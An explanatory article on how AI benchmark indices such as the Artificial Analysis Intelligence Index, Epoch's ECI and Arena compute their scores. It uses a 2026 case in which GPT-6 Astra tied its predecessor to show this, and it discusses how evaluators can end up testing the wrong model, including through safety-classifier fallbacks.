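# Can AI benchmark indices be trusted when two models get the same score?

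## What is a benchmark index, and how is its score built?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks may be answering exam questions, fixing software bugs, or writing a report from a folder of office documents. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each benchmark tests only a small part of what a model can do, and the best models soon score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, which researchers call saturation. A benchmark index is meant to address both problems by combining a model's results on several benchmarks into one number.

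The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Readers began to question it on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and it got exactly the same score as the model it replaced, GPT-5.6 Sol. How much a tie means depends on how the scores are calculated, and index providers do not all use the same method. The research group Epoch AI estimates one underlying ability from whatever results it can gather. The website Arena ranks models by its visitors' votes.

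### From one question to one number

HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI refined from an older benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. To test a model on one of these questions, the evaluator's software wraps the question in a request and sends it through an API, the interface between the software and the model. The request goes to an endpoint, which is one hosted copy of the model. The same model may have endpoints at several companies.

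The evaluator sends the model instructions and settings along with each question. On HLE-Diamond, the model is instructed to give an explanation, an answer and a statement of confidence. One setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Artificial Analysis sets it to 0.6 for models that reason before answering, unless the developer recommends another value. It also lets those models write up to the maximum output length their developer allows.

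Reasoning effort is another setting, and it can change a score considerably. It controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, and developers offer it in steps with names like low, medium, high and max. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five index scores for the model: 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at high, 55 at xhigh (the next step up) and 57 at max. Each entry on the index is therefore a model at a particular setting, and two settings of the same model can tie.

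After a model answers, a grader decides whether the answer is correct. On HLE-Diamond, the grader is a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort. It receives the question, the reference answer and the response, then picks out the response's final answer and reports whether it matches the reference answer, allowing small differences in numbers. On other benchmarks, the grader is an ordinary program, such as a test suite that runs the code a model has written.

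Each verdict becomes a 1 or a 0, and for most right-or-wrong benchmarks Artificial Analysis averages these under a rule with the name pass@1, meaning that the model must be right on its first attempt:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here p is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and k is the total number of attempts across all questions and repeats. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each of them three times, which makes 198 attempts. A model that succeeds in 120 of them scores 60.6%. A task that the model passes in one run out of three adds a third of a task to its score, so the repeats average out some of the luck in its output without giving it extra chances.

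Terminal-Bench also differs from HLE-Diamond in that the model has to operate a computer by typing commands. This requires a harness, which is software that gives the model prompts, tools and memory and runs the task. The harness sends the model the task, then executes each command the model returns and sends back the output, for at most 500 steps on this benchmark. One task can take hundreds of requests, while an HLE-Diamond question takes one. Artificial Analysis uses a harness called mini-swe-agent for its terminal benchmarks and its own, Stirrup, for several others.

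The last steps are weighting and rounding. HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of the index, so a single question is worth 0.1 percentage points on the benchmark and 0.01 points on the index. Artificial Analysis rounds its headline scores to whole numbers, so 56.6 and 57.4 both appear as 57. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of the index on 27 October, it put Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55, yet described GPT-6.1 Sol as "within 4 points" of Claude Opus 5.5. That wording makes sense if the unrounded gap is a little over three points.

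### The nine benchmarks and their weights

Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, has four equally weighted categories. The table shows how many tasks each benchmark has and how many times the model attempts each task.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks × attempts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work (25%) | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce files for business projects that span several weeks | 91 × 1 | 15% |
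| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated business apps | 657 × 1 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer from long professional documents | 100 × 5 | 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software | 132 × 3 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do software and system tasks in a terminal | 66 × 3 | 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Do scientific research tasks in a terminal | 70 × 3 | 15% |
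| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 × 5 | 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions or decline to | 3,000 × 1 | 10% accuracy, 5% non-hallucination |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions | 1,000 × 1 | 10% |

Artificial Analysis runs all nine benchmarks itself, but outside groups built seven of them, including AutomationBench (the software company Zapier), GDP.pdf (Surge AI), FrontierCode (Cognition), and the two terminal benchmarks (Stanford researchers and their partners). Artificial Analysis sometimes runs a benchmark differently from its maker. For GDP.pdf, Surge AI sends each model the raw PDF, while Artificial Analysis sends extracted text with page images, uses a different grader, and warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. When version 5 launched, Artificial Analysis gave 60% of the index's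 weight to benchmarks with private questions or held-out answers, which developers cannot easily train on.

The percentages in different rows mean different things because the benchmarks have different scoring rules. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for its 100 tasks, about thirteen each, and an attempt counts only if it meets every criterion for its task. An answer that meets twelve out of thirteen scores zero, and the best score at launch was 33%. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for the objectives a model completes, but none if the model breaks a guardrail, for example by changing a record it should have left alone. FrontierCode gives zero for failing any check that would stop a maintainer from accepting the change, and a graded score otherwise. AA-Omniscience contributes two scores, one for the share of correct answers and one for restraint, which rewards a model more for admitting ignorance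 than for guessing wrongly.

The weights also make some tasks count far more than others. A Terminal-Bench-Science task that a model passes in all three runs adds 15/70, or about 0.21 points, to the index. It takes 21 HLE-Diamond questions to add the same amount. Passing five more science tasks raises a model's score by a full point, and a fault that spoils five of them can lower it by as much. The provider chose these weights by judging what ought to count, not through a statistical procedure, and another provider could defend a different set.

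The index mainly covers English text. Artificial Analysis measures speech, other languages and visual reasoning separately, so a new model could improve greatly at Hindi without changing its score on this index.

### Turning a rating into a percentage

AA-Briefcase, one of the most heavily weighted tests in the index, doesn't naturally produce a percentage score. Part of its grading is a list of pass-or-fail checks. For the rest, a judge, again a language model, compares the files that two models produced for the same task and picks the set with the deeper analysis or the more professional presentation, or declares a tie.

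Artificial Analysis turns these verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rate chess players. It chooses the set of ratings that best fits the models' wins and losses, counting the pass-or-fail checks as artificial matches. Only the differences between ratings matter. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis anchors the scale by setting GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000.

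A weighted average needs a number between 0 and 1, and the conversion is short:

normalised score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

The clamp turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, so an Elo of 500 or below gives 0 and an Elo of 2500 or above gives 1. The anchor model, at 1000, gets 0.25. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase at the launch of version 5 with an Elo of 1812, which converts to 0.656 and, at a weight of 15%, adds 9.8 points to the index. A reader of the files would notice a lead of 100 Elo points more often than not, but that lead adds only 0.75 points to the index and may disappear after rounding.

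Elo ratings drift as new models join and new matches take place. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index. This keeps old scores steady, but later comparisons no longer correct them.

### A worked example

Suppose two models, A and B, with the following scores. All the scores are invented; the weights are the real ones.

| Benchmark | Weight | A's score | A's points | B's score | B's points |
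|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15 | Elo 1500 → 0.50 | 7.5 | Elo 1300 → 0.40 | 6.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| GDP.pdf | 5 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| FrontierCode | 15 | 0.40 | 6.0 | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15 | 0.60 | 9.0 | 0.60 | 9.0 |
| CritPt | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
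| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| **Index** | **100** | | **52.0** | | **52.0** |

B is clearly better at programming, and A would win about three-quarters of the comparisons on office work, yet their index scores match to the decimal. In a weighted average, a gain on one test can cancel a loss of the same weighted size on another, so two very different models can tie even if nobody made a mistake. The index can also hide where a mistake occurred. If a testing fault had lowered B's FrontierCode score by ten points, B's index score would be 50.5, and that score alone wouldn't show that the problem was in FrontierCode.

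Such mixed profiles are normal among the highest-scoring models. When version 5 came out, six models each led at least one of the nine benchmarks, and Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked first overall, led three.

### Epoch's index: one ability behind many tests

A weighted average works only if every model is run on every test. Epoch AI wanted to compare models across years, but hardly any benchmark stays useful that long, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for old models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way around this, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind funded the work and provided some of the staff.

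The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers. If enough pupils took both papers, the overlap reveals which paper was harder, and the examiner can place everyone on one scale. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the ECI assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

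A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a shallow slope and ARC-AGI a steep one. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

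ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes well between two models of nearly equal strength if both are near its level, but it barely distinguishes between very weak models or between very strong ones. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in benchmark design. A thousand questions of equal difficulty measure precisely within a narrow range of model strength, while varying their difficulty covers a wider range but leaves fewer questions, and so more noise, at each level.

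Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the whole table of scores. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. Epoch reports the average of that range as the model's ECI, along with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because Epoch estimates all the values together, a model's ECI can shift slightly when results for other models come in, according to Epoch's guide to the index.

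The scores come from three kinds of source, which are not equally trustworthy. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current fit covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14, which are mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. Developers may publish only flattering results. Epoch acknowledges this risk and tries to reduce it by including scores from the other two groups. Ho and colleagues add that external sources generally do not use the same harness for every model. A gap between two models' scores on such a benchmark may therefore be partly due to different harnesses.

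Before fitting, Epoch adjusts the scores. It rescales them so that the score expected from guessing, such as 25% on a four-option test, counts as zero. It also corrects for known errors in the questions. In the first version of FrontierMath's lower tiers, 43% of the problems turned out to be faulty, so a model that solved the remaining 57% would receive full marks. When a model has several results on one benchmark, from different effort settings or hosting companies, Epoch keeps the highest.

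The ECI keeps a model's highest score on each benchmark, so a bad result from a faulty endpoint drops out if another endpoint worked properly. If the faulty run was the only one, its result stays in, though the model's other benchmarks dilute it. The ECI also doesn't show differences between effort levels. In a data table from Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.63 at both low and xhigh effort, because both rows use a single value for the model. On the Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra's scores at low and max effort are 14 points apart.

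The larger simplification is to give each model a single ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no one number can really capture what a model can do, and say they chose the assumption for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended the other way. The problem is clearer when people take the tests too. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and hardly beat chance on specialist science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale cannot make the puzzles easier for people and the science questions easier for models, so the post uses four abilities instead of one.

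Because an overall score can obscure differences between fields, Epoch also publishes separate scores for some of them. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an overall ECI of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra 164, the reverse of their overall order.

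### Arena: ranking by blind votes

Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, without a question set or answer key. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking, so a famous name doesn't directly help a model.

The site converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of Elo, which finds the ratings that best explain which models beat which. *Arena-Rank*, a post from when the site was still called LMArena, describes a version of the ranking that allows for a response's style, since visitors may favour how it is written as well as what it says. It also describes a reweighting for models that have had fewer battles. The software prints a 95% confidence interval next to each rating. In the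 post's sample, OpenAI's o3 is rated 1079 (1073 to 1086) and a version of ChatGPT-4o is rated 1078 (1071 to 1085), so the votes are no reason to prefer either model.

These ratings reflect things a fixed benchmark leaves out, such as a tone people dislike or a clumsy answer to an everyday request. They measure correctness on hard questions poorly, because voters don't have to check the answers and often couldn't. They also have no upper limit and no natural zero, so Epoch leaves Elo-style benchmarks out of the ECI. Artificial Analysis instead includes its own Elo ratings in an average by choosing 500 and 2500 as the end points of the scale.

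All the votes come from Arena's own site, where model developers submit unreleased models under codenames, sometimes in many variants. A variant joins the public ranking under its official name only if the developer chooses to release it and it meets Arena's rules. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the laboratories whose models it ranks.

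## What happened when GPT-6 Astra scored the same as GPT-5.6 Sol?

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Artificial Analysis published its own results the same day. Astra scored 61 at max effort on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, then the current version, matching GPT-5.6 Sol's existing score. Artificial Analysis wrote that Astra "sits beside GPT-5.6 Sol in Intelligence", five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also trailed Meta's newly released Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis has since rewritten the article, but the blogger Simon Willison quoted the original passage that day.

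Astra's higher price made the result look worse. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times Sol's $4 and $20. Part of that gap came from a cut in Sol's price, which was $5 and $30 at its launch in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). Astra needed fewer tokens than Sol to do the same work. But according to the summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, performance was similar and the higher price outweighed the saving in tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the cost of running the whole index on Astra as $3,013.

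The tie was partly due to rounding. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), listed index scores of 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1, so Astra was 0.3 points ahead of Sol.

Astra's 0.3-point lead was smaller than the rise in Sol's own score since July, when Sol scored 59 on version 4.1. Even if the July score was as high as 59.49 before rounding, Sol had gained about 1.4 points by September. Some of that rise may have come from the August update to version 4.1.1, in which Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders on three benchmarks and updated the tasks and grading of a fourth. It reported that most models' scores moved by less than a point. For a new generation of model, a 0.3-point lead is hardly better than an exact tie, so Astra's small gain still needs an explanation.

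### The gains and losses behind the tie

Astra's results on the separate benchmarks differed considerably from Sol's. The largest change was on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and whether a model holds back when it doesn't know the answer. Sol's hallucination rate was 92%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 92% of the questions it didn't get right and declined the rest. Astra's rate was 51%. A model can lower this rate by declining more questions, including some it could have answered, but Astra's share of correct answers was also 4 points higher than Sol's. It gained 6 points on Humanity's Last Exam as well, the predecessor of HLE-Diamond.

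Astra trailed Sol by the most on GDPval-AA v2, which Artificial Analysis adapted from an OpenAI dataset of work tasks in 44 occupations. Models receive Elo ratings on this test, as they do on AA-Briefcase. Astra's rating was about 80 points below Sol's, which means Sol would be expected to win about 61% of comparisons between them. Astra also scored 2 to 3 points lower than Sol on each of three other tests: τ³-Banking (using software tools in a simulated bank), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents).

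One possible reason for the drop on GDPval-AA is that Astra stopped working sooner. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the rewritten version of the launch article, reports that Astra averaged 24 turns per task, where a turn is one exchange between the model and its harness. Sol averaged 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 60. The benchmark allows 250, so the limit doesn't explain Astra's low average. On AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Astra beat Sol on analysis and on the pass-or-fail checks but did worse on presentation. Judges comparing two sets of files may have preferred Sol's more polished ones. Artificial Analysis reported both the turns and the ratings but did not test whether taking fewer turns lowered Astra's rating.

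Each change's effect on the index is its size multiplied by its weight, so the weights determine how far the changes cancelled each other out. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights for version 4.1 in June and announced no new ones in the August update. The index converted GDPval-AA ratings the same way it now converts AA-Briefcase ratings, so 80 Elo points counted as 4 percentage points on the benchmark.

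| Benchmark | Weight | Astra's change from Sol | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | +41 points | +1.64 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | +6 points | +0.72 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | +4 points | +0.32 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | about −80 Elo (−4 points) | −0.80 |
| τ³-Banking | 14% | −2 to −3 points | −0.28 to −0.42 |
| SciCode | 8% | −2 to −3 points | −0.16 to −0.24 |
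| AA-LCR | 6% | −2 to −3 points | −0.12 to −0.18 |
| **Sum of the known changes** | **72%** | | **+1.0 to +1.3** |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | unknown | unknown |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | unknown | unknown |
| CritPt | 6% | unknown | unknown |
| **Actual difference** | **100%** | | **+0.3** |

The three gains add up to 2.7 points, and the four known losses offset about half of that. The effects of Terminal-Bench, GPQA and CritPt can't be calculated separately, but if the known changes add up to a net gain of 1.0 to 1.3 points and the actual gain was 0.3, these three together must have lowered Astra's score by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Rounding in the published figures could change this estimate by about 0.3 points, which is too little to eliminate the loss.

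GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, probably didn't cause the tie. In OpenAI's own tests Astra scored 96.0% on it and Sol 94.6%, which would have added less than a tenth of a point to the index. The remaining candidates are Terminal-Bench 2.1 and CritPt, a set of physics problems. A fall of five to seven points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 alone would be enough to explain the tie. That would be surprising, because OpenAI measured a gain of more than 20 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer and harder version.

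Astra tied with Sol only because it hallucinated less. Without that improvement, it would have scored about 59.6, or 1.3 points less than Sol. Taken together, its results on the remaining 96% of the index were slightly worse than Sol's. A law firm worried about invented facts would have had good reason to pay for Astra, while a company that wanted finished slide decks might reasonably have kept Sol.

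The GDPval-AA result was uncertain. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis had revised how it estimated the ratings and put Astra's deficit at about 45 Elo points instead of 80. Under the old weights, that deficit would have lowered Astra's index score by 0.45 points instead of 0.80. The 0.35-point difference is slightly larger than Astra's whole lead over Sol.

### The measurements that disagreed

Astra scored clearly higher than Sol on Epoch AI's index. Lee reports overall scores of 166 for Astra, the highest of any model, and 162 for Sol. How much a four-point gap affects performance on a particular benchmark depends on how steeply that benchmark's scores rise with the index. If Sol scored 50% on a benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's, Epoch's formula would predict about 58% for Astra. If the slope were as steep as ARC-AGI's, the formula would predict about 70%.

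OpenAI's launch figures also mostly favoured Astra, though by very different amounts.

| Test | What it measures | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research tasks in a terminal | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | Workflows across business apps | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software and system tasks in a terminal | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
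| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a desktop computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Changes to real software | 47.5% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

OpenAI chose which test results to publish, and for each test it reported the best score at any effort setting. It reported 99.9% for Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, but the score fell to 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, according to EconoTimes (2026). EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra, although the dataset is OpenAI's own. The fall that Artificial Analysis measured therefore can't be compared with a company figure.

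Still, the launch figures suggest how the two models could have tied without anyone making a mistake. None of the eight tests in the table was part of version 4.1.1 of the index. That version had no benchmark devoted to mathematics, where Astra set a record on Epoch's scale, and none that required a model to operate a desktop, so Astra could improve greatly in both without gaining a point. Sol was already so close to 100% on GPQA Diamond, which the index did include, that a perfect score from Astra would have added only about 0.3 points.

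Differences in what the tests cover don't fully explain the equal scores. Astra did worse than Sol on some tests in the index, including tests of work OpenAI said it had improved. OpenAI described Astra as better at producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, yet the judges in GDPval-AA preferred Sol's work. On DeepSWE, OpenAI put Astra 1.4 points ahead of Sol, while Artificial Analysis, in its article of 9 September, put it 4 points behind, at 68% against 72%. Neither gap is large, and the two organisations may have used different versions or settings, but their results rank the models in opposite orders.

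Artificial Analysis also had a Coding Agent Index, which tests a model together with the programming harness its developer supplies. For OpenAI, that is Codex. Astra scored 67.0 and Sol 65.1. At max effort the two cost about the same per task, because Astra's lower token use made up for its higher price. So even on launch day, Artificial Analysis's coding index was more favourable to Astra than its general index was. Still, the 1.9-point lead was much smaller than the Terminal-Bench 4.0 results might have led a reader to expect.

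### What readers suspected

Some readers took the score at face value, and a few joked online that OpenAI should have called the model GPT-5.7. 爱范儿's *GPT-6 Astra贵了2.5倍，但我却没看到期待中的提升* (2026), a Chinese review, complained in its title that Astra cost 2.5 times as much without the hoped-for improvement. The review itself was more mixed. It noted that Astra's lead in programming over Claude Fable 5.1 was small, but praised the results on computer use, where the average time for a task fell from about 75 minutes to 40 in OpenAI's simulations. The Intelligence Index does not count speed, so a model that does the same work in half the time gets the same score.

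Other readers blamed the index. Some asked whether its benchmarks were still worth following, since its rankings no longer matched their experience with the models. The Korean article *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (서, 2026) compares the score with the praise Astra had received elsewhere. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called the model a generational leap. Both men stand to gain from Astra's success, so their praise is weak evidence against a test result. The article also cites the technology site The Decoder, which argued that existing benchmarks did not capture Astra's real progress.

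The dispute mattered in South Korea because, as 서 explains, the government had used the Intelligence Index in a programme to select the country's own foundation models. Motif 3 had the highest index score in the second round, 47, but was eliminated on the overall assessment. That had already started an argument about "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model for benchmark scores at the expense of general ability. Astra's score raised the opposite worry, that the index could underrate a good model. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, said that some gap between benchmarks and practical use was unavoidable and warned against relying too heavily on benchmarks.

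Some people also suspected that something had gone wrong in the testing of Astra, understandably, because it was surprising that a new flagship model didn't beat its predecessor. But no public evidence shows that Artificial Analysis tested the wrong model, used the wrong settings or lost answers to failed requests. Few people could have checked the result, since OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations. Willison, for one, hadn't yet tried the model when he wrote about its scores.

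As far as is known, Artificial Analysis hasn't publicly replied to the suspicion either. Its rewritten launch article reports new scores without discussing the old tie or mentioning a faulty run or a retest. The company also hasn't explained why Astra fell on τ³-Banking, SciCode and AA-LCR, or what happened on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and CritPt, where the arithmetic suggests a further loss. Its remark about the number of turns is the closest thing to an explanation, but it concerns only GDPval-AA.

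On 4 September, the day after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 of the index, on which Astra was 4 points ahead of Sol. The company said it had been planning parts of the update for months and had held changes back to keep the index stable during the recent launches. The announcement doesn't mention the tie, but it lists repairs to the grading of two tests on which Astra had lost points. Slow but correct code would no longer count as a failure on SciCode, and AA-LCR had received corrected answer keys. Even if grading faults had caused all of Astra's losses on these tests, fixing the faults would have added at most about 0.4 points to its score of 61.2.

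## Can an evaluator test the wrong model without noticing?

Yes, because an evaluator who uses an API sees only the text that comes back, not the model that wrote it. Text from a different model usually looks ordinary, so the evaluator charts the score under the name in the request. There is no evidence that this happened to GPT-6 Astra, but people disputed which model had earned the published scores after the launches of Reflection 70B in 2024 and Llama 4 Maverick in 2025. Researchers have developed statistical tests that can check a model's identity from its answers.

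### From the name to the model

The simplest cause is a wrong identifier. Names such as "gpt-5.6-luna" and "gpt-6-luna" differ by a few characters, and an evaluator who reuses the settings from an earlier launch may forget to update the name. An API normally rejects a name that doesn't exist, but it accepts a valid name even when the evaluator meant a different model. The run then finishes without errors and gives roughly the old model's score.

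Some model identifiers are aliases, which point to whichever version the developer currently recommends. When the developer moves an alias to a new version, the same request reaches a different model, possibly halfway through a benchmark. Evaluators can avoid this by requesting a fixed version where the developer offers one. They can also save the model name returned with each response, although it may only repeat the name in the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, describes a record of a switch between models that gives the replacement's exact version but can repeat the name the user requested for the model it replaced.

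Requests may also pass through a router, a service such as OpenRouter that forwards them to many hosts. Epoch AI found that one host, Amazon Bedrock, didn't receive the correct reasoning effort from OpenRouter for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. A dishonest reseller can also answer with a cheap model while charging for an expensive one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) audited 28 endpoints of unofficial resellers and found that 7 were inconsistent with the models they claimed to offer. Most of the 7 claimed to be premium Claude models.

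Any company can host its own copy of an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, or weights. Many hosts save memory by quantizing the weights, which means storing each number less precisely. The model keeps its name, but its answers change slightly and can become less accurate.

Finally, the developer may give the evaluator a special build. Early access is normal, and Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's cooperation before its release. But an evaluator who tests an early build has to either trust that customers will get the same build or test again after release.

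### What "max with fallback" means

Artificial Analysis lists Anthropic's model as "Claude Fable 5.1 (max with fallback)". "Max" is the reasoning effort, and "with fallback" means that other models answered some of the questions.

Fable 5.1 has safety classifiers, programs that check requests for things like help with malware or dangerous biology. If a classifier declines a request, the user can have the API retry it on another Claude model. Artificial Analysis (2026) used the "default" setting, in which Anthropic chooses the replacement based on the type of request. The replacements, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, produced about 4% of the output tokens across the index.

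The resulting score is a mixture:

S = (1 − f) S₁ + f S₂

Here f is the share of tasks that go to the fallback model, S₁ is the first model's score on the tasks it answers itself, and S₂ is the fallback model's score on the rest. Fable 5.1 scored 66 at its launch, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the whole index. If f is 0.04 and S₂ is 63, then

S₁ = (66 − 0.04 × 63) / 0.96 ≈ 66.1

so the fallback lowered the score by only about 0.1 points. This is a rough estimate, since a share of tokens isn't a share of tasks and the flagged tasks aren't typical ones. But even if the fallback models had got everything right or everything wrong, S₁ would lie between 64.6 and 68.8. If Artificial Analysis had instead counted every declined request as a failure, the score would have been about 63.5, barely above Opus 5.

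The effect can be far larger on a single benchmark. When Claude Fable 5, the previous version, came out in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of index tasks, mostly science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of results for Fable 5, one with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 declined and one counting those questions as failures. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with Opus 4.8's answers included, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th without them.

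In the formula, (1 − f) S₁ was 55.56 and f S₂ was the remaining 37.62. Neither model can get more than 100% of its own questions right, so Opus 4.8 must have answered between 38% and 44% of the test. A large part of the 93% score therefore reflected Opus 4.8's scientific knowledge rather than Fable 5's. Yet Fable 5's overall score on Vals AI's index hardly changed, at 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it.

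An evaluator can miss a fallback to another model if the software saves only the text of each answer, because Anthropic's API puts the answering model's name in a separate field. In Claude Code, a harness that some evaluators used for Fable 5, the switch appeared only in a separate log. A refusal without a fallback is also easy to overlook, because it arrives as a normal response rather than an error. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that such a refusal typically scores zero and looks the same as a real failure. The institute's software records which model gave each answer.

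Long tasks carry an additional risk because, after one fallback, Anthropic's API sends later requests in the same conversation to the fallback model for about an hour without trying Fable first. In a terminal task with hundreds of requests, a single flagged command could therefore result in a weaker model completing the rest of the task.

The "with fallback" label also matters when comparing scores. On version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gave 53 to both GPT-6 Astra (max) and Claude Fable 5.1 (max with fallback), so one model tied with a combination of models. The combined score is useful to customers who turn the fallback on, because they get the same combination, but those who leave it off get refusals instead of the fallback's answers.

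### Reflection 70B

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B and called it the best open model in the world. He said he had built it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to check its own reasoning. Artificial Analysis tested the weights, which anyone could download. On 7 September, a day after the announcement, it reported that Reflection had scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and significantly lower than Llama 3.1 70B, according to OODA Loop's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud*.

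Shumer replied that the test had used the wrong weights. According to The Decoder (2024), he said that the upload had gone wrong, that the public files were a mix of several models, and that his company's own copy did better. He then gave selected people access to a private API. Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reports that Artificial Analysis couldn't reproduce his results through that API either.

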